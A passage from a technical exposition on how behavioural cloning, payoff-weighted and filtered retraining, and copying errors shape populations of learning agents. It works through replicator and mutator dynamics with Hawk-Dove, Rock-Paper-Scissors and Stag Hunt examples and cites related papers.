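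Blending matters less when the demonstrators all do roughly the same thing. On 90 robot tasks, Lazzati and colleagues tested policies that predict several actions at once and can therefore commit to a plan. The policies succeeded 89.2 per cent of the time when all the actions in a sequence came from a single draw, and 93.5 per cent when each action came from a separate draw, so keeping to one plan brought no advantage. But these policies showed little sign of containing several distinct plans, so a game population with two opposed strategies is a harder case.

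With continuous actions, blending can produce an action that nobody took. Suppose half the drivers in a dataset steer one metre to the left of an obstacle and half steer one metre to the right. A policy that minimises squared error outputs the average of the recorded actions, which here is zero, so the clone drives straight into the obstacle.

Fitting a bell curve instead preserves the spread of the actions, but straight ahead is still the most likely action. If the process repeats, the curve's centre wanders at random and its variance shrinks by an expected factor of 1 − 1/M per generation, as diversity does for discrete strategies. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) points out that no output disappears completely in a nearly continuous space, so researchers need a continuous version of the Wright-Fisher model.

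Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian theory that offspring are an average of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin objected that blending would swamp any rare favourable variant. But averaging probabilities does less harm to rare variants than averaging actions. Gilestro proved that a rare item has the same expected share in the next sample whether the learner copies one random parent or the average of all of them. If the item is rare enough, its chance of survival is also the same. The average of more parents is more likely to include the item, but at a proportionally lower frequency.

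### Selection through the supply of data

Training data may depend on payoffs even if the developer ignores them. A trading agent that goes bankrupt stops producing trades, and users abandon an assistant that keeps failing. Successful agents then supply more of the training data, which causes selection even if nobody weights or filters the recordings.

Whether the replicator equation also returns depends on how supply varies with payoff. Let g_i be the average amount of data that one user of strategy i supplies, and let ḡ be the average over the population. If a new population reproduces the strategies in the pooled data in their recorded proportions, the next share of strategy i is x_i g_i / ḡ. Now suppose that supply is a linear function of payoff, g_i = a + b f_i, with b positive and the same a and b for every strategy. The change in the share is then

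[b / (a + b f̄)] x_i (f_i − f̄).

This is a step of the replicator equation, and the fraction in front sets the step size. When a is zero, it becomes the earlier rule that uses only the other agent's payoff, which *Imitation Dynamics with Payoff Shocks* (2014) calls "imitation of success". If 20 per cent of the population are Hawks, they would supply 0.2 × 3.4/2.92 = 23.3 per cent of the data. With only 100 independent recordings, the standard deviation of that share is 4.2 percentage points, so chance could easily hide the 3.3-point gain in any one generation.

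Strategies can also supply different numbers of moves for reasons unrelated to payoff. If a Dove's display takes three recorded moves and a Hawk's attack takes one, the Hawks in the same population supply only 7.7 per cent of the moves. Plain cloning then favours Doves because their displays take more moves. Counting each encounter once would remove this bias.

Selection by users has a similar requirement. If users abandon poorly performing agents and replace them with copies of randomly chosen ones, they follow a version of Schlag's proportional reviewing, which Mertikopoulos and Viossat call "imitation driven by dissatisfaction". This process gives the replicator equation only if the abandonment rate falls linearly as payoff rises and users hold all strategies to the same standard.

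*Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with constant step size* (2013) covers the case where each type's standard depends on its own payoff. Suppose Hawk users expect between 0.5 and 1.5 times a Hawk's normal earnings, with every value equally likely, and abandon an agent that earns less than they expect. They abandon half of the Hawks that earn the normal amount, whatever that amount is. If Dove users expect between 0.5 and 1.25 times a Dove's normal earnings, they abandon only a third of the Doves that earn the normal amount. Doves therefore spread even when Hawks earn more.

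Users may also see only which of two agents did better, not by how much. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) studies the imitate-if-better rule among agents who compare single games, and finds that it reduces to the replicator equation only in certain cases. Hawk-Dove with the payoffs used here is one of those cases, but Schlag's example of a safe and a risky action is not. If a share h of the population are Hawks, a random Hawk's result beats a random Dove's with probability 1 − h and loses with probability h. The difference, 1 − 2h, equals the Hawks' average payoff minus the Doves'.

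Users of image generators already make this kind of selection. Midjourney offers four images for a prompt, and a public dataset collects the ones that users enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) describes this example and models a user as picking each image with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is the image's reward to the user. With two images to choose from, a short calculation shows that the shares of different outputs change by one step of the Fermi rule with β = 1. This step is close to the replicator equation only when the differences in reward are small.

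Ferbach and colleagues proved that repeated retraining on the chosen outputs pushes reward towards its maximum, and that all outputs with lower rewards eventually disappear. Their proof assumes that an output's reward never changes. In Hawk-Dove, the reward for playing Hawk falls as Hawks become common, so the result doesn't carry over to games like this. What users like may also differ from what earns a high payoff. In one of Gilestro's simulations, agents scored only on how well they agreed with one another converged on a poor solution.

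The calculation above also assumes that an agent's share of the data determines its influence on the next generation. That holds for exact tables, but neural models can behave differently. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) retrained eight language models for five generations on a shared pool of text the models had written. One of them, Phi-2, wrote between 12.5 and 90 per cent of the pool. If the other models had copied the pool exactly, a larger share for Phi-2 would have brought them closer to its style.

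Whatever Phi-2's share of the pool, the other models never ended up closer to it than when all eight contributed equally. All the models drifted together towards a style with fewer common words such as "the" and "of", whose frequency fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words in the equal-share population. When Phi-2 wrote 90 per cent of the pool, the models mostly moved in the same direction but lagged about two and a half generations behind. Liu and Han measured writing style, and strategies in a game may spread more faithfully. If they do not, the better strategy could fail to become more common even when the supply of data is perfectly linear in payoffs.

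## Cloning weighted or filtered by payoff

Selection can happen unintentionally, when successful agents supply more data, or deliberately, when a developer weights each recording in proportion to the payoff it earned. With unlimited recordings and exact tables, this payoff-weighted cloning moves a population by exactly one discrete-time step of the replicator equation.

### The replicator step

Let x_i be the share of strategy i in the recordings and f_i its average payoff. Payoff-weighted cloning looks for the policy π that maximises

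Σ x_i f_i log π(i).

Plain cloning maximises the same sum without the payoffs, and the solution follows in the same way. At the maximum, x_i f_i / π(i) must be equal for all strategies. Because the probabilities sum to one, this ratio must be the average payoff f̄, so

new x_i = x_i f_i / f̄.

The share therefore changes by x_i (f_i − f̄) / f̄, which is the right-hand side of the replicator equation divided by the average payoff. Hawks go from 20 to 23.3 per cent of the population, as they did when agents supplied data in proportion to their payoff, because counting a recording twice has the same effect as having two recordings.

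The developer doesn't need to know any average payoffs. Each Hawk that met a Hawk counts as 1 and each Hawk that met a Dove counts as 4, and in a large dataset these weights average 3.4. This works only because the weights are linear in payoffs, as in Schlag's theorem.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove the corresponding result for problems with many states. Reward-weighted regression is a reinforcement learning algorithm that records the current policy, refits it to the recordings and repeats. Each recorded action counts in proportion to the return that followed it, meaning the sum of later rewards, with distant rewards discounted. Let Q(s, a) be the value of action a in state s, which is the expected return from taking that action and then following the current policy. Let V(s) be the average of these values under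 the policy. The refitted policy is

new π(a | s) = π(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s).

So every state has its own replicator step, with action probabilities in place of population shares and action values in place of payoffs.

The weights have to be positive. If an action had a negative total weight, the learner could raise the sum above without limit by pushing that action's probability towards zero. A developer whose payoffs include losses must therefore add a constant c to all of them first. The constant has no effect on the replicator equation, where it cancels, but in payoff-weighted cloning it remains in the denominator:

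change in x_i = x_i (f_i − f̄) / (f̄ + c).

If c is 10, the share of Hawks rises from 20 to only 20.7 per cent. After ten generations it is 27 per cent, compared with 45 per cent without the constant. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos study the same formula as a model of biological reproduction. They write it as x_i (1 + δf_i) / (1 + δf̄), where δ is the time between generations. Adding c to every payoff is equivalent to setting δ to 1/c, so the zero point of the payoffs determines the step size.

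Multiplying all payoffs by a positive number changes nothing, but nonlinear transformations, which researchers often use to make rewards positive, can change which action wins. Štrupl and colleagues show that increasing transformations can change the best policy, contrary to an earlier paper's claim about a broad class of them. In Schlag's example, action A always yields 3 and action B yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. Weighting by payoff favours B, by 4 to 3, but weighting by the square root of the payoff favours A, by 1.73 to 1.26.

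### How much each generation gains

If the payoffs f_i are fixed, the new average payoff is Σ x_i f_i² / f̄. The average of the squares equals f̄² plus the variance, so

new f̄ = f̄ + Var(f) / f̄.

This is a discrete version of the biologist R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem that natural selection raises fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. An even mix of A and B has an average payoff of 3.5 and a variance of 0.25 between the two actions, so one generation raises the average to 3.57. Improvement stops once all the strategies in use earn the same, because the variance is then zero.

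With many states, Štrupl and colleagues prove that refitting never lowers the policy's value in any state, and raises it in every state where the available actions differ in value. If the first policy gives every action some probability, repeated refitting converges to an optimal policy. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining gap to the optimum shrinks at least geometrically, and in one of their examples it shrinks no faster. In the single-state case, the ratio of A to B is multiplied by 3/4 each generation, so A's share drops from 50 to 5 per cent in ten generations. With 10 added to every payoff, the factor is 13/14 and A's share after ten generations is still 32 per cent.

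All of this requires exact policies. Štrupl and colleagues leave convergence with neural networks open and expect a local optimum at best.

### Keeping only the successes

When a task can only succeed or fail, the payoff is 1 or 0, so weighting by payoff means keeping the successes and discarding the rest. Filtered cloning is therefore a special case of payoff-weighted cloning. The formula is the same, with Q(s, a) as the probability of success after action a, and in this case it is Bayes' rule. Russo calls this method success conditioning, and developers of language models use it widely.

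Russo shows that a single round of cloning only the successful actions can improve a policy very little. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.495 and another with probability 0.505, and the current policy chooses each half the time. The first action then accounts for 49.5 per cent of the successes and the second for 50.5 per cent, and the cloned policy chooses them with these probabilities. The success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1 per cent of the gap to always choosing the better action. Each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the better action by 505/495, so the policy needs about 230 rounds to choose it 99 per cent of the time.

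The gain of 0.00005 is again the variance, 0.000025, divided by the average, 0.5. Russo turns this into an identity with three equal quantities at every state. The first is the relative improvement from switching to the new policy for one action. The second is the distance between the two policies, measured by the χ² divergence,

Σ π(a) (new π(a) / π(a) − 1)².

The third, which Russo calls action-influence, is the variance of the success probabilities divided by the square of their average. In the example, all three are 0.0001. A developer can calculate the χ² divergence using only the two policies, without running the new one, to learn how much the update should help.

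Russo also shows that filtering solves a trust-region problem, meaning that it finds the largest estimated improvement within a permitted distance of the old policy. Other such methods, including TRPO, let the developer set that distance. In filtering it is determined by the data and equals the action-influence averaged over successful runs. Exact filtering therefore can't make a policy worse in a fixed environment, and when it fails, the policy hardly changes.

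The χ² divergence penalises raising the probability of rare actions especially heavily. If an action has a probability of one in ten thousand, a policy within a χ² divergence of 1 can raise it to only about 1 per cent. The same limit on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a more common measure of distance, would allow about 16 per cent. Like any copying rule, filtering spreads a good strategy slowly when few agents use it.

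### Thresholds, top fractions and exponential weights

Most games have more than two possible payoffs, so a developer who wants to filter has to define success. Russo describes one safe method, which is to rescale payoffs to between 0 and 1 and keep each recording with a probability equal to its rescaled payoff. In Hawk-Dove, this means keeping every recording that earned 4, three quarters of those that earned 3, and so on. On average, this gives the same result as payoff-weighted cloning, but it discards some data.

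Filtering by a threshold is more common than weighting by payoff, and it can work better or much worse. Take an equal mix of safe action A and risky action B again. If the developer keeps only results above 5, every remaining recording shows B, so the whole population plays B, the best action, after one generation. With a threshold of 2, all of A's results pass but only 40 per cent of B's do, so A's share rises to 71 per cent and the average payoff falls from 3.5 to 3.29.

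Russo gives an exact formula for such cases. A threshold replaces the true payoff with a proxy, the probability of passing. Compared with faithful weighting, it multiplies the one-step improvement by

√(action-influence of the proxy / action-influence of the payoff) × correlation,

where the correlation is between the actions' proxy values and their true values. With only two actions, the correlation is 1 or −1. The threshold of 5 multiplies the gain by 7, and the threshold of 2 multiplies it by −3. In a simulation with 100 actions, Russo found that moderately high thresholds did much better than faithful weighting, because the best action passed reliably and the others often failed. Very high thresholds selected actions with poor average payoffs and occasional large wins.

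In a game, a proxy can also change where the population ends up. The table shows what several selection rules do to a Hawk-Dove population that starts with 20 per cent Hawks, assuming unlimited recordings.

| Selection rule | Hawks after one generation | Eventual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by payoff | 23.3% | half Hawks |
| Keep payoffs of 2 or more | 16.7% | all Doves |
| Keep payoffs of 3 or more | 20% | no change |
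| Keep only payoffs of 4 | 100% | all Hawks |
| Keep the top half | 32% | half Hawks |
| Keep the top tenth | 100% | all Hawks |
| Weight by e^(average payoff) | 31.3% | half Hawks |
| Weight by e^(payoff of each recording) | 38.7% | 88% Hawks |

None of the three fixed thresholds leads to the equilibrium. A threshold of 3 removes selection completely, because both Hawks and Doves pass it exactly when they meet a Dove. Only a Hawk can earn 4, so a threshold of 4 makes every agent a Hawk. All of them then earn 1, so the next dataset is empty. A rule that keeps the best tenth also makes every agent a Hawk immediately, because Hawks that met Doves make up 16 per cent of the recordings and so fill the whole top tenth.

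Many reinforcement learning algorithms use exponential weights, multiplying each action's probability by e^(βQ) and rescaling. Adding a constant to all payoffs then has no effect, but multiplying them changes the step size, which is the reverse of payoff-weighted cloning. The outcome depends on which payoff goes into the exponent (last two rows of the table). If the developer first estimates each strategy's average payoff and uses that, the population still settles at half Hawks, with an average payoff of 2.5. If each recording is instead weighted by the exponential of its own payoff, an occasional payoff of 4 outweighs many payoffs of 1, and the population settles at 88 per cent Hawks, with an average payoff of about 1.45.

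Filtering also wastes data when good recordings are rare. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep all recordings and give each a weight that falls exponentially with the gap between its return and the best return, with a correction for ranges of returns that contain few recordings. Their policies take a target return as an extra input, which is called return conditioning. Weighting and a penalty that keeps policies close to the data improved one such method by 18 per cent and another by 8 per cent on simulated walking and running tasks. Without these changes, one of the methods could perform much worse when the target was higher than any return in the data.

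Return conditioning has a further weakness in games, because an opponent who randomises makes the results of actions uncertain. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeated training of this kind finds optimal policies when the result of every action is certain. For some cases, it also proves that the policies stay nearly optimal when results are nearly certain. When results are less certain, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly alter the learned policy's performance. A Hawk-Dove policy with a target of 4 will play Hawk, since only Hawks have ever earned 4, but it earns 4 only if the opponent plays Dove.

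### Retraining on what people choose

Image generators that retrain on users' favourite outputs are a case of exponential weighting. In the model by Ferbach and colleagues, users pick one of K images, and the chance of picking an image with reward r is proportional to e^r. In the limit of large K, each round of retraining multiplies an image's share by e^r and divides it by the population average of e^r, which is the replicator step with e^r as the payoff. With finite K, no share can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. The average of e^r rises each round by at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of e^r, divided by the highest possible value of e^r.

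After t rounds with large K, the multipliers combine to e^(tr). Ferbach and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models on people's preferences, leads to the same distribution. That method maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and t rounds of curated retraining correspond to a penalty weight of 1/t. Each round therefore has the effect of lowering the penalty, so the model can move further from the original without anyone changing a setting.

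In experiments on small photographs in ten classes, Ferbach and colleagues ran ten rounds in which they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choices and retrained the generator. When the reward was the probability a classifier assigned to an image showing an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded the classifier's confidence in its top prediction. This reward was not designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became increasingly unequal. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

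*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the model to users with different tastes. With many candidates to choose from, an output's weight is e^r averaged over users, where r is the reward each user gives it. The average weight rises by at least the variance of the weights divided by their mean. Averaging exponentials favours divisive outputs. If everyone gives one image a reward of 1, its weight is 2.7. If half the users give another image a reward of 2 and the other half give it −1, its average reward is only 0.5 but its weight is 3.9, so it takes over.

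Zhao and colleagues prove that retraining on curated outputs alone converges but is unstable. Two images with equal rewards keep their relative shares, but if their rewards differ at all, one eventually disappears. Adding a fixed share of reference data, such as real images, each round can make the limit stable. When users choose among a finite number K of images, their proof requires this share to exceed (K − 1)/K, which is half for two images and three quarters for four. They leave open what happens with less reference data.

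### When everyone else is learning too

All the proofs of steady improvement above assume a fixed environment, in which the value of an action changes only when the learner's own policy changes. In a game, that value also depends on the other agents, who are being replaced at the same time.

In Hawk-Dove, a new agent that plays Hawk 23.3 per cent of the time would earn 2.94 against the old population of 20 per cent Hawks. That is above the old average of 2.92, exactly as the variance formula predicts. But once the whole population has moved to the new mix, agents no longer face the old population, and the average payoff falls to 2.89. Russo's guarantee that filtering can't lower performance fails for the same reason, and so does the use of the χ² divergence to predict improvement.

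In potential games, a different quantity still improves at every step. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, study agents who share resources such as roads, where each resource's cost depends on how many agents use it. These games are equivalent to potential games. Each agent weights each action by a constant minus the action's expected cost. This is payoff-weighted cloning with a separate model for each agent and unlimited recordings. The constant may differ between agents, as long as all weights are positive.

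The proof uses an inequality by Baum and Eagon, which applies to any polynomial P in the agents' action probabilities that has no negative coefficients. Multiplying each probability by the derivative of P with respect to it, then rescaling each agent's probabilities to sum to one, increases P unless the probabilities stay the same. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct a P whose derivatives are the agents' weights and whose value is a constant minus the expected potential. A lower potential means lower costs. Each round of cloning is then a Baum-Eagon update, however much it changes the probabilities. If the rest points are isolated and every action starts with positive probability, play converges to a Nash equilibrium.

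When both players in every encounter receive the same positive payoff, the average payoff is itself a polynomial of this kind, so it is again guaranteed to rise.

Exponential weights don't share this robustness. In an example by Palaiopanos and colleagues, two agents with identical starting policies choose between two identical resources, and from almost every such start they alternate between two policies forever. A Hawk-Dove population that weights each strategy by e^(5f_i) follows the same equation and ends up alternating between about 14 and 86 per cent Hawks. If the resources in the example have different costs, the same algorithm can become chaotic. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare the two kinds of weighting in a simplified version of Hawk-Dove. Payoff weighting converges at every step size, while exponential weighting stops converging above a threshold, which for the payoffs used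 here is an exponent of 4f_i.

### An outward spiral in Rock-Paper-Scissors

Payoff-weighted cloning does worse than the replicator equation in zero-sum games. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the population follows a closed loop under the replicator equation but spirals outwards under cloning.

To keep the weights positive, let a loss pay 1, a tie 2 and a win 3. If r, p and s are the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors, their payoffs are

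f_R = 2 + s − p, f_P = 2 + r − s, f_S = 2 + p − r.

The two players in any encounter earn 4 between them, so the average payoff is always 2. Each share is therefore multiplied by its payoff and divided by 2, and the product of the shares becomes

new rps = rps × (f_R f_P f_S) / 8.

The three payoffs always sum to 6. Positive numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so f_R f_P f_S is at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and it reaches 8 only when r, p and s are all one third. At every other state with all three strategies present, the product of the shares shrinks. That product is largest at equal thirds, the only Nash equilibrium, so a population that starts anywhere else can never converge to it. The product also can't level off above zero, because it could do so only where f_R f_P f_S equals 8, which happens only at equal thirds. The population therefore spirals out towards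 states where at least one strategy has disappeared.

If half the population plays Rock and a quarter each play Paper and Scissors, Rock earns 2, Paper 2.25 and Scissors 1.75, and the product of the three shares shrinks by 1.6 per cent in the first generation. Near the equilibrium of equal thirds, the population's distance from it grows by about 4 per cent each generation and by a factor of 2.4 each cycle.

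### Smaller steps, averages and reference data

Adding a constant to the payoffs makes the steps smaller, which slows the spiral but does not stop it. With 10 added, the payoffs sum to 36 and average 12, so the same argument shows that the product still shrinks at every step. The distance from equal thirds grows by 16 per cent per trip, and a trip takes about 131 generations instead of 22. If the developer raises the constant by one each generation, the total outward movement is finite and the population never reaches the edge. It still keeps cycling, as it would under the replicator equation, but more and more slowly.

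Smaller steps help more in games where the replicator equation converges. If the payoff for a win is 3.5 instead of 3, the replicator equation spirals inwards to equal thirds. Cloning weighted by these payoffs still spirals outwards near the equilibrium, but adding 10 to every payoff makes the steps small enough that it spirals inwards.

Averaging over generations works in zero-sum games even when the latest generation is far from equilibrium. Let d_i be the amount by which strategy i's payoff exceeds the average in a given generation, and let ε be one divided by the average payoff, including the added constant. Each generation multiplies the share of strategy i by 1 + εd_i. The share can never exceed one, which limits how often the strategy can do better than average. Using log(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for z between −½ and ½, this limit over T generations becomes

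average of d_i ≤ log(1 / initial x_i) / (εT) + ε.

After many generations, no strategy can earn more than about ε above the average against an opponent drawn at random from all past generations. For payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, ε is one half, which is too large to be useful, but adding 10 to each payoff reduces it to one twelfth. The developer has to keep the old policies and draw from them, because the newest one may play Rock almost every time. In other games, averaging gives a weaker guarantee. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos note that averages lead only to coarse correlated equilibria, patterns of joint play in which no player would gain by committing to one action in advance. Players can meet this condition while using only strictly dominated strategies.

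Reference data can stop the spiral. If a share α of each generation's data comes from a fixed, even mix of the three moves, the distance from equal thirds is multiplied by 1.04(1 − α) each generation, where 1.04 is the 4 per cent growth. Near the equilibrium, an α of about 4 per cent is enough to turn the spiral inwards, and an α of 10 per cent shrinks the distance by about 6 per cent per generation.

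This works so well because the even mix in the reference data is already the equilibrium, which a developer would not normally know. If the reference data contain too much Rock, the population settles away from equal thirds. For small errors and an α of 10 per cent, its distance from the equilibrium is about a third of the reference data's distance. Combining the two remedies by also adding 10 to the payoffs raises that to about nine tenths, because selection becomes so weak.

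## Copying errors and lost strategies

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a clone matches its weighted data exactly, but a neural network only approximates them, as Gilestro's networks did. In a game, the network's errors act as mutations. They lower the population's payoff, but they can also bring back a strategy that no agent uses, which exact copying never does.

### The error threshold

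Let q_ji be the probability that an attempt to copy strategy j produces strategy i. Payoff-weighted cloning then gives

new x_i = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji / f̄,

and the continuous-time version is the replicator-mutator equation,

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i f̄.

Without errors, it reduces to the ordinary replicator equation.

Suppose that most of a population uses a strict equilibrium strategy that earns 1, and that a rival strategy earns r, which is less than 1. A fraction e of the copies of the common strategy come out as the rival, and no errors go the other way. If the rival's share is y, its share in the next generation is

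new y = [ry + e(1 − y)] / [1 − y + ry].

Setting the new share equal to the old one and dividing by 1 − y gives

y = e / (1 − r).

With r = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the rival settles at 10 per cent of the population, ten times the error rate, because selection against it is weak and copying errors keep adding to it. With r = 0.5, it settles at 2 per cent. The average payoff is 0.99 in both cases, because the less harmful error is proportionally more common.

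When e reaches the error threshold, 1 − r, the formula gives a share of one and the better strategy disappears. It still earns more than its rival, but only a fraction 1 − e of its copies are accurate, too few to outgrow the rival's. With r = 0.9, the threshold is 10 per cent. Adding 10 to every payoff, which helped to stabilise some games in the previous section, raises r to 10.9/11 and lowers the threshold to 0.9 per cent. The same 1 per cent error rate would then destroy the equilibrium.

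The threshold can be much lower when payoffs depend on what others do. In the Stag Hunt, hare hunters earn three quarters as much as stag hunters when nearly everyone hunts stag, which suggests a threshold of 25 per cent. But each error also lowers the payoff of the remaining stag hunters. If a fraction e of stag copies come out as hare hunters, the share s of stag hunters can be constant and positive only if

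4s² − (7 − 4e)s + 3 = 0,

and this equation has no real solution once e exceeds about 1.8 per cent. With 1 per cent errors, a population that starts with everyone hunting stag settles at 95 per cent stag hunters. With 2 per cent errors, it ends up all hare.

### Where the errors lead

In the same game, if hare copies sometimes come out as stag hunters, a mostly hare-hunting population survives error rates of up to 18.75 per cent, ten times the limit for errors in the opposite direction.

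Copying errors in both directions harm the better strategy less than errors that all favour its rival. In the example with fixed payoffs of 1 and 0.9, an error rate of 10 per cent eliminates the better strategy if all errors produce the rival. If 10 per cent of the rival's copies also come out as the better strategy, that strategy keeps 60 per cent of the population. Neural networks' errors are probably less evenly balanced, because networks fit some policies more easily than others. A policy that always takes the same action, for instance, is easier to fit than one that depends on small details of the state.

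A simpler form of the equation is useful when errors do not depend on which strategy an agent was trying to copy:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + M(c_i − x_i).

Here M is the strength of the errors, and c_i is the fixed proportion of errors that produce strategy i. Like the reference data in the previous section, the last term pulls the population towards a fixed mix of strategies.

Strict equilibria survive when M is small because selection already pushes nearby states back towards them. Around the closed loops of zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors, selection pushes neither inwards nor outwards, so even a tiny error term determines the outcome. If errors produce all three moves equally often, the product of the shares changes at the rate

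d/dt log(rps) = M [1/(3r) + 1/(3p) + 1/(3s) − 3],

where r, p and s are again the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors. The right-hand side is positive everywhere except at equal thirds, so the product keeps rising and the population spirals in to the equilibrium.

One-sided errors also stop the cycling, but they move the resting point in a surprising way. If every error produces Rock, the population settles at

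r = 1/3, p = 1/3 + M, s = 1/3 − M.

Rock is no more common than before. Paper beats the extra Rock players, so Paper spreads until it cancels the inflow. With M = 0.05, the population settles at 33 per cent Rock, 38 per cent Paper and 28 per cent Scissors. A developer who saw too much Paper might look for a bias towards Paper in the network and find none.

Errors that favour already common strategies push the population outwards instead. Sampling from a policy at temperature T multiplies small deviations from equal thirds by 1/T. Payoff-weighted cloning with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 increases these deviations by 4 per cent per generation, so a temperature slightly above 1.04 is enough to turn the spiral inwards. Any temperature below 1 makes the spiral expand faster.

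### Adding mutation to a learner

Bauer, West and colleagues (2026), in *Mutation-bias learning*, add such a pull to Cross learning on purpose. Each learner makes the usual Cross update and then adds

αM(c_i − π(i))

to the probability of every action i, where α is the step size. The proportions c_i must all be positive, so the learner never abandons an action for good. In the earlier Hawk-Dove example, with α = 0.1 and a 20 per cent probability of playing Hawk, Cross learning raises that probability by 0.0024 per step on average. An M of 0.05 and an even mix for c add another 0.0015.

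Bauer and colleagues prove that as α goes to zero, the learners follow the simpler replicator-mutator equation, with one population for each player, over any finite time. Without mutation, the multi-population equation has no mixed equilibrium that attracts all nearby paths. Mutation removes this obstacle by acting like an extra payoff of Mc_i/x_i, which is large for rare actions and makes any "stable" game strictly contractive. A stable game satisfies the same inequality as a strictly contractive one, except that the sum may also be zero, as it is in zero-sum games.

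Their convergence theorem follows from this. In a stable game, for any neighbourhood of the Nash equilibria, however small, there are settings of M, c and α with which the learners enter it infinitely often, with probability one. They may leave between visits, so the theorem does not guarantee that they settle there. The resting point of the equation is also only an approximate equilibrium, because the pull never stops. A smaller M brings it closer to a true equilibrium but slows learning. Bauer and colleagues suggest starting with a large M and reducing it, but have not proved that this works.

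They tested the algorithm against three others. One was their own variant, which estimates the value of each action and chooses by exponential weights. Frequency-adjusted Q-learning also estimates values, and corrects for the fact that a learner updates rarely chosen actions less often. WoLF-PHC ("win or learn fast") changes its policy slowly when it is winning and quickly when it is losing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutation-bias learning was the slowest of the four and stopped slightly short of full defection, as the theory predicts. The other results, with each algorithm playing against itself, were:

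| Algorithm | Matching Pennies | Rock-Paper-Scissors, 3 moves | 5 moves | 9 moves | Three-player Matching Pennies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-bias learning | reached | reached | reached | reached | failed |
| Variant with exponential weights | reached | reached | reached | failed | failed |
| Frequency-adjusted Q-learning | reached | reached | failed | failed | failed |
| WoLF-PHC | reached | reached | reached | failed | failed |

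"Reached" means that play came close to the Nash equilibrium in every run. Mutation-bias learning needed about 500,000 steps in Matching Pennies and 900,000 in the nine-move game. Bauer and colleagues accept that other settings might allow the three competing algorithms to reach equilibrium, but without a theory there is little guidance on how to find those settings.

In the three-player game, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. The only equilibrium is for everyone to flip a fair coin, but all four algorithms settled into what looked like a fixed cycle. If a win pays 1 and a loss −1, small deviations from the equilibrium spiral outwards at a rate of ½ under the replicator equation. Mutation subtracts M from this rate, so the equilibrium is unstable for any M below ½, and the tests used 0.05. A much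 larger M would stabilise play, but mostly by pulling every player towards c. Mutation can therefore settle a neutral cycle, but weak mutation cannot overcome selection that drives players away from an equilibrium.

### Rules that look for unused strategies

Mutation reintroduces strategies blindly, whether or not they are any good. Some rules reintroduce only those that would pay. In Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamics, agents switch to any strategy that earns more than the population's average, whether or not anyone uses it:

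dx_i/dt = [f_i − f̄]₊ − x_i Σ_j [f_j − f̄]₊.

Smith dynamics compares strategies in pairs, and an agent switches from j to i at a rate equal to the payoff gap:

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j [f_i − f_j]₊ − x_i Σ_j [f_j − f_i]₊.

In an all-Dove population, a Hawk would earn 1 more than the Doves. The share of Hawks grows at a rate of 1 under both equations but stays at zero under the replicator equation. Researchers call the first two dynamics innovative. They converge to Nash equilibria in all stable games, including the zero-sum games in which the replicator equation cycles.

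These equations are difficult to apply because they require knowing what an unused strategy would earn. The learners that Zhang and colleagues designed to follow them estimate payoffs from a store of recent rewards, and any action missing from the store is given an average reward of zero. Under the Brown-von Neumann-Nash version, a missing action therefore gains probability only if the learner's recent average reward is below zero, whatever the action would really earn. Adding a constant to all the payoffs could change whether it returns. The convergence proof avoids the problem by assuming that every action has a positive probability.

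With a store of 1,000 rewards and a step size of 0.00001, the learners closely followed the two equations in Matching Pennies and in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors with one doubled payoff, and approached the equilibrium in both games. Zhang and colleagues then changed the game gradually over 2.7 million steps. They raised the stakes of one pairing to six times their normal level, lowered them again and moved on to the next pairing. Both innovative learners kept approaching the moving equilibrium. The Smith version was faster, but the Brown-von Neumann-Nash version got closer in the long run.

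Cross learning was cycling near the edge when the game began to change. As the equilibrium moved away, the cycle widened until the learner hardly ever tried some moves. By step 2.1 million, it was further from equilibrium than a player choosing at random.

Averaging over past policies works in a fixed zero-sum game, but it adapts slowly when the game changes. If the change comes after T steps, the policies from before it still have a weight of 1/(n + 1) in the average after another nT steps. A developer who keeps old policies in the mixture would need to discard them when the task changes.

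### Exact copies in population-based training

Population-based training avoids copying errors in behaviour by copying the network itself. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that control how a network trains. Each member of a population of networks repeats the following loop:

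1. It trains by gradient descent with its own hyperparameters.
2. The program measures its performance, for example by its average reward over the last ten episodes.
3. After enough training, the program compares it with the others. In one version, a network in the bottom 20 per cent takes over the weights and hyperparameters of a random network from the top 20 per cent.
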